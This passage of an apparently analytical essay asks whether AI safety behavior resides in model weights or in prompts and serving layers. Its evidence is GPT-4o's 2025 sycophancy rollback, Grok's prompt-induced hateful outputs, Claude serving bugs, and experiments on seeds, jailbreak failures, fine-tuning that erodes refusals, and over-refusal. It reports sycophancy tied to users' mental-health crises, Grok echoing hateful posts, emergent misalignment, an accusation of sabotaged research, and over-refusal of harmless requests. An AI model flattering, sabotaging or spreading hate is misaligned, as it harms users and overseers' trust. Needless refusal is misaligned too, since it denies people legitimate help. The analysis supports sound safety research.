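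The system prompt at first seemed a possible cause. Willison (2025) obtained leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the patch. The original included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", which the patch replaced with an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, which would have made this a failure of the layers around the model. According to Willison, OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" instruction was not the cause. Other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

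The patch could still help, since a prompt can restrain a tendency that it didn't create. OpenAI said it mitigated "much of the negative impact". If so, editing a few sentences of the prompt made the same weights noticeably less sycophantic, so the behavior can't be attributed entirely to the weights.

But OpenAI's decisions suggest that the prompt patch was not enough. The company began the rollback the next day and gave up whatever improvements the update contained, which would make little sense if the patch had solved the problem. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that system prompts have "a more limited impact" on a model's output than changes in post-training. Jang similarly described system prompts as too blunt a tool for teaching a model to disagree gracefully.

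The rollback doesn't rule out the view that safety resides in the developer's training process and tests. According to OpenAI, a change to the training process caused the fault, and a gap in the tests let it reach users. Preventing a recurrence would mean fixing both.

The incident supports proposition (b), that safe behavior doesn't pass to new weights unless the developer trains it in again. It also suggests that repeating the safety training may not be enough, since OpenAI kept the signal that discouraged sycophancy and the model became sycophantic anyway.

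OpenAI drew a conclusion close to proposition (c), writing that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. But it had tested the April update before releasing it, and those tests left out sycophancy. New tests with every update would not have helped if they had left it out too.

### How sycophantic the restored version was

Sources disagree about which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies it as the November 20, 2024 snapshot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a version from late March 2025, which OpenAI called GG internally.

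This matters because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Going back to November would have undone all the updates of 2025, while going back to March would have undone only the latest. The newspaper's account is more convincing, because OpenAI wrote that it had returned to the "previous" version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI went back no further because it didn't want to lose the March update's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

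If that is right, the rollback restored a model that OpenAI itself considered too sycophantic. A rollback is also a coarse remedy, because it replaces the whole set of weights. OpenAI couldn't restore an older model's manner and keep a newer model's mathematical ability.

Tests from the days after the rollback are weak evidence of how large the remaining problem was. A reporter for CNN (2025) asked the restored ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It replied that the idea could perhaps be explored philosophically or metaphorically, but that no evidence supported it literally. Grok, a competing chatbot, told her no. ChatGPT's reply was accurate, if rather accommodating, but this was only one question, and without the withdrawn version's answer to it, the test can't measure a change.

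In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Steven Adler, who had worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, agreed that the company should have had tests for sycophancy, but he asked what they would have shown. If the March version was already too sycophantic, a test that only compared each update with its predecessor would have measured the increase in April but missed the earlier problem. To catch that problem, OpenAI would also have needed a fixed limit on how sycophantic a model could be.

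The longer-term evidence comes from reports of harm. In March, before the update, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe similar problems continuing through the spring and summer. Their newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The withdrawn version was in service for about five days, so it can't explain a pattern that lasted for months.

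Together with Altman's admission, these cases are good evidence that ChatGPT's sycophancy began before the April update and continued after the rollback. They don't establish that the restored version caused the crises, because reporters were looking for such cases, and among hundreds of millions of users some will have a crisis while using ChatGPT regardless of its responses. OpenAI has published no sycophancy score for the withdrawn version, so it is unknown how much sycophancy the rollback removed.

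### Later scores

OpenAI published sycophancy scores in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. It tested the models on a fixed set of messages chosen to resemble real use and to elicit bad answers. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052, which is 64% lower, and the version that reasons at length scored 0.040. In early trials, the standard model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

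The offline test and the trials agree, which is encouraging because the two kinds of measurement have conflicted in some of OpenAI's other safety results. But OpenAI had also graded answers for sycophancy during training and used the grades as a reward signal. If similar grading produced the published figures, the improvement partly reflects how well GPT-5 had learned to satisfy the grader. Such training could remove blatant flattery but leave subtler flattery that the grader misses. After the April incident, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, had warned that people noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy only because it was so clumsy, and that future systems would be harder to catch.

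Outside researchers also found improvement, though on a related problem rather than flattery. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated mental health crises, but weaker when users expressed feelings of addiction to chatbots.

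New training that corrects one regression can introduce others. On OpenAI's own tests, the standard GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, though OpenAI judged the violations involving sexual content to be of low severity.

OpenAI's published tests for GPT-5's successors shifted to related problems. According to OpenAI, an October 2025 update to GPT-5, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, reduced undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The company also added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests, and GPT-5.1 Instant lost a small part of the October improvement on both.

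The safety results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) include emotional reliance but no sycophancy score. GPT-5.5 Instant did slightly worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on emotional reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant, and OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in trials with real users. Emotional reliance and sycophancy overlap, but a model can praise a terrible business plan without encouraging anyone to depend on it emotionally. These results therefore don't show whether GPT-5.5 Instant kept the low sycophancy that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.

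### GPT-4o after GPT-5

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained, despite the lower scores, that they had lost the rapport they had built with the old model. Altman soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts. In October he announced an upcoming version of ChatGPT that could, if users wanted, behave more like the GPT-4o people had liked.

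The same month, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI therefore still had a commercial reason to value the kind of user data that had favored the April update, though this doesn't mean that it made its later models more sycophantic.

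GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT until February 13, 2026, about six months after GPT-5's release, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Four days later, OpenAI shut down "chatgpt-4o-latest", the chat version it had offered to developers. Other versions stayed available through the API longer, and OpenAI scheduled the original May 2024 snapshot to shut down on October 23, 2026.

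## Behavior that changed while the weights did not

OpenAI first tried to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy by patching the system prompt, which helped only partly, and then restored older weights. Other developers have caused and reversed regressions without retraining a model. Their cases are the main evidence that safety does not reside in the weights alone, because the same trained network apparently behaved well one day and badly the next.

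### Changed instructions to Grok

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide* quotes xAI as saying that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

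xAI reversed the change and promised to publish Grok's system prompts, monitor its answers around the clock, and stop employees from editing the prompt without review. Whoever made the May change had got around the existing review, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports.

The direct evidence for this explanation is xAI's own statement. The company did not disclose who had made the change or how, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. The explanation is still plausible, because the fault appeared suddenly and concerned one topic, which Grok raised even when nobody had asked about it. An instruction could easily cause that, but it would be a strange side effect of training.

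xAI offered better evidence two months later. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, an update to the code that feeds the bot had accidentally brought back a set of obsolete instructions. xAI's engineers ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see which ones matter, and identified three lines as the cause. One told Grok to tell it like it is, without fear of offending the politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these lines made Grok echo hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused.

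The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then removed the obsolete code and published a new system prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that the new prompt told Grok to always assume bias in the media and on X, so these changes did not simply restore the earlier state.

Because a prompt ablation leaves the weights unchanged, it can show that certain lines were necessary for the bad behavior, but not that they were sufficient. (xAI's statement gives no figures for how often Grok misbehaved with and without them.) An instruction to match the tone of a post produces Nazi rhetoric only in a model that complies with it, and Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A model with firmer refusals might not have followed the same three lines.

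xAI had also edited Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend to encourage politically incorrect claims, according to PolitiFact reporter Czopek (2025). Czopek pointed to Grok's training as well as its instructions. xAI then replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9, so a comparison of the bot before and after the repair would have involved different weights as well as different prompts.

New York Times reporters applied system prompts from different dates through Grok's API and asked 41 political questions, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion,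 which xAI presumably did not intend. The Decoder does not specify whether the reporters used one underlying model throughout. If they did, the prompts alone caused these shifts.

Grok 4 soon had a problem that could arise without any change to its weights or prompt. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral meme about "MechaHitler", and gave that as its answer. The same system would have answered differently before the meme existed. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and notes that the company responded by editing the prompt.

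### Faults in serving Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's first notice, quoted by Willison in *Claude degraded quality*, described a faulty rollout of its serving software that had degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. The rollout was only part of the problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published in September, traced the complaints to three overlapping faults.

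The earliest began on August 5, when the software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first, the software misrouted 0.8% of requests. After a routine change on August 29 to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing. Anthropic began deploying corrected routing on September 4.

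Starting on August 25, a configuration error on one type of chip made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic rolled back the faulty configuration on September 2.

The third fault shows most clearly how behavior can change without any change to the weights. The weights determine how probable each possible next word is, and the serving software picks from the most probable ones. New code exposed a hidden bug in the operation that finds those words, which sometimes left out the most probable one. Anthropic's engineers reproduced the bug in a small program that gave correct results on ordinary processors. They confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled the code back for that model on September 4. They did the same for Claude Opus 3 on September 12, because user complaints fit the bug, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they never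 reproduced the fault there.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In its postmortem, Anthropic discussed the quality of answers and reported no loss of safety. A bug that discards the most probable word could in principle discard the first word of a refusal, but Anthropic described no such case.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes a second round of complaints, in spring 2026, to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, and says that the API was unaffected. Since API customers were using the same models, this is evidence that the problems did not come from the weights.

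- On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It restored the old default on April 7 after users complained.
- On March 26, it introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. Engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10.
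- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt limiting the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic removed the line four days later.

Anthropic had tested the length limits in Claude Code's system prompt for several weeks without finding a regression. It found one only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 on the same day as the length limits, so a user could easily have blamed the new weights. But the drop also appeared with the older Opus 4.6, which points to the prompt. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

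### The same model through different interfaces

In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) compared how models behave on their public websites and through their APIs. They asked each model to rate the scientific reliability of several statements from 0 to 100. The main statement presented ethnic nationalism as evolutionary biology. They set the temperature to 0 for the API tests and tested the websites by hand.

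In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the statement in all 15 runs on the website but gave it a score of 25 in all 20 runs through the API. If both used the same weights, as the shared name implies, something in the surrounding layers caused the difference, which is too large to be chance. The website's system prompt is an obvious candidate, but sampling settings, filters and routing may also differ, and the researchers could not separate their effects. An auditor who tested only the API would have missed the refusals on the website, which is what most people use.

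Scarso and colleagues also report that refusals disappeared within one version cycle, but their evidence for this is weaker. Through the API, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in November and 3 of 20 in February 2026. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, refused in none of 20. The comparison is like for like, but the February results alone could be luck, because a model that refuses 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of never refusing in 20 runs. Pooling both rounds for GPT-5.1 gives 9 refusals in 40 runs, and a difference that large from GPT-5.2 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

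For Claude, the comparison is less direct. The researchers tested Opus 4.5 only through the API, where Opus 4.1 had not refused either. They tested Opus 4.6 only on the website, where it gave a score of 15. This contrasts with Opus 4.1's refusals on the same website, but the tests were three months apart, and Anthropic could have changed the website's instructions in between.

The study's account of a "silent patch" to Grok has a similar weakness. In late October 2025, Grok 4's ratings on the website ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75, while the average through the API stayed at 24.8. An edited prompt is a reasonable guess, because Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts. But xAI may instead have started sending website users to a different model, Grok 4 Fast, which scored exactly 70 in every API run later that month. In that case,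 the new website ratings came from different weights.

A model can behave differently even through two APIs from the same company. *OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior* describes a model that researchers had fine-tuned to write ungrammatically. At temperature 0, almost 90% of its answers contained errors through OpenAI's older Chat Completions API, but only 10% did through the newer Responses API.

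The researchers conjecture that the behavior differs because the two APIs label text differently. The newer API labels text as input or output, while the older one labels it only as text. If OpenAI's software turns these labels into different markers in the model's input, a model fine-tuned with the old marker may have learned to misbehave only when that marker is present. The researchers suspected that only fine-tuned models were affected, but a commenter reported a difference in the ordinary GPT-4o mini too. Models that the team had trained to be misaligned showed no clear overall difference in misalignment between the APIs, though their answers to some prompts differed.

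Users in *Inconsistent Fine-Tune Behavior*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, suggested other causes. Some found that models fine-tuned on images behaved like the ordinary GPT-4o through the newer API, as if the software had fallen back to the original weights. Another user suspected that OpenAI was inserting a system message. The fallback theory does not fit the ungrammatical model well, because users generally found that text-only models worked normally. Whatever the cause, a developer who tests a model through one API cannot assume that the results hold for the other.

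### How to attribute a change

Asking a chatbot why it changed is unreliable. During the May incident, Grok gave what it said was the wording of its secret instruction, but language models often invent such details. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reports a similar objection from the software founder Drew Breunig, made when users later accused Claude of sabotaging AI research tasks. He wrote that after a failed session the model almost always apologizes, even if its decision was right.

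A better procedure has four steps:

1. Query dated snapshots of both versions through the same API, with the same prompt. The consumer product is a poor place to test, because ChatGPT may route even a single sensitive message to another model, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). Even a snapshot fixes only the weights. An OpenAI employee's 2023 assurance that API models "are static", quoted by Willison, in *The API does not just change without us telling you*, would not rule out a serving fault like Anthropic's.
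2. Repeat every prompt on each version, as Chen and colleagues did for GPT-3.5's opinion answers. Setting the temperature to 0 is no substitute, since GPT-5.1 Chat still refused in some runs and not in others.
3. Keep the weights fixed and vary one layer at a time, including individual lines of the prompt.
4. Put the old weights back while keeping the new layers.

Steps 3 and 4 can reveal that neither the weights nor the layers caused the regression alone. Let *B(w, l)* be the share of harmful requests that a system refuses with weights *w* and layers *l*, and suppose, with invented numbers, that

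B(old, old) = 95%, B(new, old) = 90%, B(old, new) = 90%, B(new, new) = 40%

The update causes a 55-point drop. Each change alone causes a 5-point drop, and the remaining 45 points come from the combination. Someone who changes the weights first will therefore attribute 5 points to the weights and 50 to the layers, while someone who changes the layers first will attribute 5 to the layers and 50 to the weights. Grok's behavior in July may have been a combined effect of this kind, if a compliant model was given instructions that a less compliant one would not have followed.

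How quickly a developer reverses a change is also weak evidence of whether the weights changed. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew restrictions on its new model Claude Fable 5 after two days. It had not told users that the restrictions altered answers to some questions about language-model research, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). Removing a filter or an instruction that fast would be easy, but so would replacing a fine-tuned variant with the original model if the original was ready.

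The table applies the four steps to the main deployed cases. "None" means the available evidence gives no good reason to attribute the change to different weights.

| Case | Evidence about the cause | Attribution to weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's | Repeated runs of a security exercise with OpenAI's classifiers off | Strong, though the difference may be one of skill |
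| GPT-4's stricter refusals, June 2023 | Dated snapshots, same prompts and known retraining, but possibly a new filter | Partial |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy, April 2025 | Older weights restored, but with an adjusted prompt and no published scores | Partial |
| Refusals in GPT-5.1 Chat and GPT-5.2 Chat | Same API and prompt, but few runs and undated model names | Partial |
| Grok, May 2025 | xAI's statement about the prompt | None |
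| Grok, July 2025 | xAI's ablations of the prompt | None for the sudden change |
| Claude, August and September 2025 | Faults found in the serving software and reversed there | None |
| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | API unaffected; ablation of one prompt line | None |
| Claude Opus 4.1, website and API | Opposite behavior under one model name | None |
| OpenAI's fine-tuned model, two APIs | Same model name; cause unknown | None |

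The number of cases in each category is weak evidence of how often each cause occurs. Causes outside the weights are much easier to prove, because a developer can delete a line from a prompt and rerun a test in minutes, while testing the effect of one reward signal means training the model again. Most of the explanations also come from the companies responsible, which may find a rogue employee or obsolete code less embarrassing than a badly trained model. Among the cases not attributed to the weights, only Grok's involved plainly harmful output to the public. Anthropic's faults made Claude less useful, but nobody has shown that they made it less safe.

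## Controlled experiments on retraining and safety behavior

Unlike companies updating a deployed model, experimenters can repeat a training run exactly or with only one change. They mostly use open models far smaller than ChatGPT's, because each comparison requires training a model many times.

### The same recipe twice

In December 2023, after users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, OpenAI replied through ChatGPT's account on X that training chat models "is not a clean industrial process", as CIO Dive reports. It said that different training runs, even on the same datasets, can produce models that differ noticeably in personality, writing style, refusal behavior, test performance and political bias. *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (Nagpaul, 2024) attributes the statement to Altman. OpenAI gave no measurements. It also said it had not updated the model since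 November 11, so variation between runs could explain the laziness only if the November version had been lazy from the start.

An OpenAI developer known as Roon has given a similar reason why the company cannot recreate GPT-4o's personality by retraining. *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*, published by The Decoder, reports Roon's explanation that training involves random elements, such as those in reinforcement learning, so each run produces slightly different behavior even with the same data. Both statements come from people in a position to know, but neither quantifies the differences.

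Researchers measure the effects of chance in training by changing the random seed, a number that fixes the random elements of a run, such as the order of the training examples. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such experiment in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They pretrained three models on each of 25 collections of data, then gave each of the 75 base models the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models with about one billion weights each. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

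They wanted to know whether two models fail on the same prompts, so they correlated the failure rates prompt by prompt. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The researchers corrected for this with a standard formula,

corrected *r* = *r* / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

where each ρ is the reliability of one model's scores, estimated by comparing one half of its answers with the other half. For example, if both reliabilities were 0.9, a raw correlation of 0.73 would become 0.81.

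| What two models have in common | Corrected correlation | Chance that a prompt which almost always works on one also does on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training recipe, pretraining data and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Post-training recipe and pretraining data | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Post-training recipe only | 0.779 | 58.7% |

This is close to the comparison needed to separate safety in the weights from safety in the recipe, and it suggests that a model's weak points depend on its base model. Repeating post-training on the same base gave models with nearly the same weak points. Repeating pretraining as well, on the same data, changed almost as many weak points as changing the data did. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the most effective in 67% of pairs from the same base, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data.

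Repeating a training run with the same seed does not reliably reproduce the same model. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its original seed, the resulting models correlated at only 0.844 with the original and with each other, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds. Tiny differences in how the processors carry out the arithmetic are enough to change the course of training. This supports Roon's claim, at least for pretraining. A developer who has deleted a set of weights probably can't recover the same model by repeating the training.

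The study's automated judge often missed refusals, and an audit lowered the average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. But two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, without knowing which model wrote each one, and again found that models from the same base agreed more closely.

How often a model fails is a different question from where it fails. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in overall failure rates to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed, all with wide margins of error. A single model's rate typically lay 3.44 points from the average for its data. If the same proportions apply to that figure, the post-training seed alone would typically shift a model's rate by √(3.44² × 19/51), or about 2.1 points. Two models that differ only in that seed would then usually be 2 or 3 points apart. Some regressions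 in developers' tables are no bigger. GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, lost 2.8 points on self-harm, though OpenAI's models may vary more or less between runs than the small models in this study.

Other studies found larger gaps between seeds. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a Llama model and a Mistral model on general instructions, five times for each combination of model and data. In the most extreme case, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of 440 unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. The difference was about 40 requests between models that a developer would have described identically. Some of this difference may come from randomness in the answers, because repeated tests of one unchanged model also gave varying scores.

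Over-refusal may be even less stable. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained a Qwen model with three recipes, using two random seeds for each. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points in unsafe answers to harmful requests and 8.0 points in over-refusal on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Two seeds are too few to estimate the usual spread, but they show that an 8-point change in over-refusal after an update could be due to chance alone.

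Some answers also change without retraining. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), 5% to 12% of prompts flipped between refusal and compliance on a single unchanged model at temperature 0, and 12% to 24% did at temperature 1. The judge's inconsistency accounted for some of these flips.

### Later training that weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on ordinary, harmless data could make it less safe. According to a summary by Fraser and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model both gave more harmful responses on average after training on general-purpose instructions. The finding mattered because many companies fine-tune models for their own products without intending to make them less safe.

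Later studies have supported this finding. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found more harmful compliance in Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on grade-school mathematics, sentiment classification, or code. Fraser and colleagues found a substantial increase with every model and dataset they tried, so the effect was larger than the variation between seeds, although its exact size was hard to measure.

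To test whether the training process itself was responsible, they also had the Llama model answer the questions in the training data and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The resulting model was only slightly more harmful than the original and far less harmful than one trained on human-written answers. On one of the two datasets, harmfulness fell at first. Changing the weights therefore doesn't by itself destroy much safety behavior. The damage seems to come mostly from new content or a new style of answering, and an update would have little purpose without at least one of these.

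*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations for why safety behavior is so easily lost. Safety training may affect mainly the first few words of an answer, or a small part of the network, and the much larger body of pretraining data may pull the model back toward its earlier behavior. These explanations could all be true, and each would make refusals easier to lose than knowledge that the model uses throughout its answers.

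OpenAI reports that training a model to give wrong answers in one narrow field can lead it to behave unethically in unrelated ones, an effect known as emergent misalignment. OpenAI found the effect in reinforcement learning as well as in fine-tuning on examples. A developer would not normally train on wrong answers deliberately, but a large dataset may contain some.

The loss can also happen within a single post-training pipeline. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), Lu, Tang and Cavallaro made six copies of a partly pretrained model and finished pretraining each on a different kind of text, equal to about 1% of the model's earlier training text. All six then went through the same fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals. After it, they scored within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability.

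Every copy then went through preference training on the same general data, learning to favor the better of two answers. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had last read ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in the copy that had last read text about harmful requests and how to correct unsafe answers. The gap was widest on the harmful questions in XSTest, where the rates fell by 51.9 and 35.7 points. The copies diverged similarly when preference training was replaced with reinforcement learning on a mathematical task, and when a different family of models was used.

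This bears on proposition (b), on whether safe behavior passes to new weights. The base model provided partial protection, but this did not show up in any test Lu and colleagues ran before the last stage of training, so a developer comparing the copies at that point would have called them equally safe.

The protection may also require far more safety text at commercial scale. It appeared only when the safety text came last, and it nearly disappeared when that text amounted to a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training. For a model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens (fragments of text), safety text equal to 1% of that training would be 40 billion tokens, compared with the 500 million that Lu and colleagues used.

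### Preserving refusals during new training

The obvious remedy is to keep showing the model safety examples while it learns something else, which researchers call replay. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, compared two ways of using such examples. They trained a Mistral model and a Llama model on three unrelated tasks in succession: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. They added the same 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 examples. Of these 500, 350 were refusals of harmful requests and 150 were helpful answers to harmless requests written to look suspicious.

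Training minimized the total

L = L(task) + β · L(example answers) + α · L(original model)

The β term penalizes the model for departing from the supplied answers to the safety examples. The α term, a form of distillation, penalizes it for scoring possible next words differently from the original model on those examples. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado set each coefficient to 0 or 1 to test the two methods separately and together.

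With both terms off, the models ended up complying with more harmful requests than the originals in every task order, but the size of the increase depended heavily on which task came last. The table gives the average changes from the original Mistral model, in percentage points.

| Method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied answers only (β) | −51.1 | +53.4 |
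| Original model's scores only (α) | −5.4 | +5.1 |

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado describe distillation as preserving safety while adding far less over-refusal than training on the supplied answers. That is true of the totals, but relative to the original model, both methods added roughly one point of over-refusal for every point of harmful compliance they removed. Distillation was better at preservation because it kept the model close to its original behavior. Training on the supplied answers made the model much more restrictive, which many users would also call a regression.

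Whether staying close to the original model is desirable depends on how safe that model was. The first method reduced the share of harmful requests Mistral answered by 51.1 percentage points, so the original must have answered at least 51.1% of them. A model trained to imitate it inherits that weakness. Combining the methods reduced some of the over-refusal caused by the supplied answers, but it also made Mistral comply with more harmful requests.

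Scores on the three tasks were similar under the different methods, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed both the loss of safety without replay and the extra refusals with it.

### The number and form of safety examples

If refusals are missing after an update, a developer also needs to know how much training it takes to restore them. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) provides the most detailed figures, but for instilling refusals in base models that had never had safety training. Kim and Kim fine-tuned each model on general instructions and between 256 and 2,048 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"), an explanation of the danger, or both.

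The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. In each cell, the first figure is the share of plainly harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark that the model answered, and the second is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that it refused.

| Safety examples | Stock refusal only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3%, 54% | 2%, 35% | 2%, 60% |
| 512 | 0%, 68% | 2%, 29% | 1%, 63% |
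| 1,024 | 1%, 75% | 3%, 33% | 0%, 64% |
| 2,048 | 1%, 82% | 2%, 34% | 0%, 66% |

For direct requests, 256 examples were nearly enough. Using 2,048 barely changed harmful compliance, but it raised the share of harmless requests refused by the model trained on stock refusals from 54% to 82%. The model trained on explanations showed no such rise. These false-refusal rates are high partly because Kim and Kim counted an answer that began with a disclaimer as a refusal, even if the model then helped.

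More examples did help on some tests. With explanations only, Llama answered 6% of the harmful requests in a second benchmark, MaliciousInstruct, after 256 examples and none after 2,048. The trend was less regular for other models. On the same benchmark, Mistral's rate went from 6% to 12%, then 8%, then 4% with each doubling of the number of examples, though some of that variation is probably noise.

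Kim and Kim suggest that a stock apology teaches a model to react to alarming words instead of the meaning of a request. To test this, they trained Llama on explanations but added an apology only to the examples containing one chosen word, such as "shoot". Compliance with harmless questions containing the chosen word then fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot" and from 80% to 70% for "drug". For "money" it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the apologies were attached to any of the other four words. Most of the drop for "money" therefore didn't depend on attaching apologies to that word, and apologies anywhere in the data seem to have made the model more reluctant in general.

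The wording of the explanation also mattered. With 256 examples that named the requested action ("Counterfeiting money is illegal...") instead of referring to "this kind of behavior", Llama's false refusal rate fell to 25%. It answered 4% of the AdvBench requests, only slightly more than the 3% it answered with the vaguer explanations.

Training on a few hundred examples was much less effective against disguised requests. The Llama model trained on 256 explanations still complied with 25% of the prompts in HarmBench and 29% of those in SORRY-Bench, two broader safety benchmarks. By the same measurements, Meta's own chat version of the model refused only 17% of the harmless requests, half as many as Kim and Kim's model, while answering 7% of the AdvBench requests. Restoring a refusal rate therefore takes only a few hundred examples, but matching a commercial developer's balance between refusing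 harmless requests and answering harmful ones probably takes considerably more work.

*Safety for Whom?* found that additional training could reduce over-refusal while increasing harmful compliance, so training longer can't simply replace better examples. The paper recommends measuring both over-refusal and harmful compliance to decide when to stop training.

These results don't establish how hard it is to repair a model that has lost its refusals. Such a model may relearn them faster because traces of the old training remain, or the newer training may interfere. One example in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) suggests that recovery can be incomplete. A judge gave a damaged model's description of an image a misalignment score of 95. After further training on safe data, the model's description scored 55 and was still judgmental and stereotyped.

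### Differences from commercial updates

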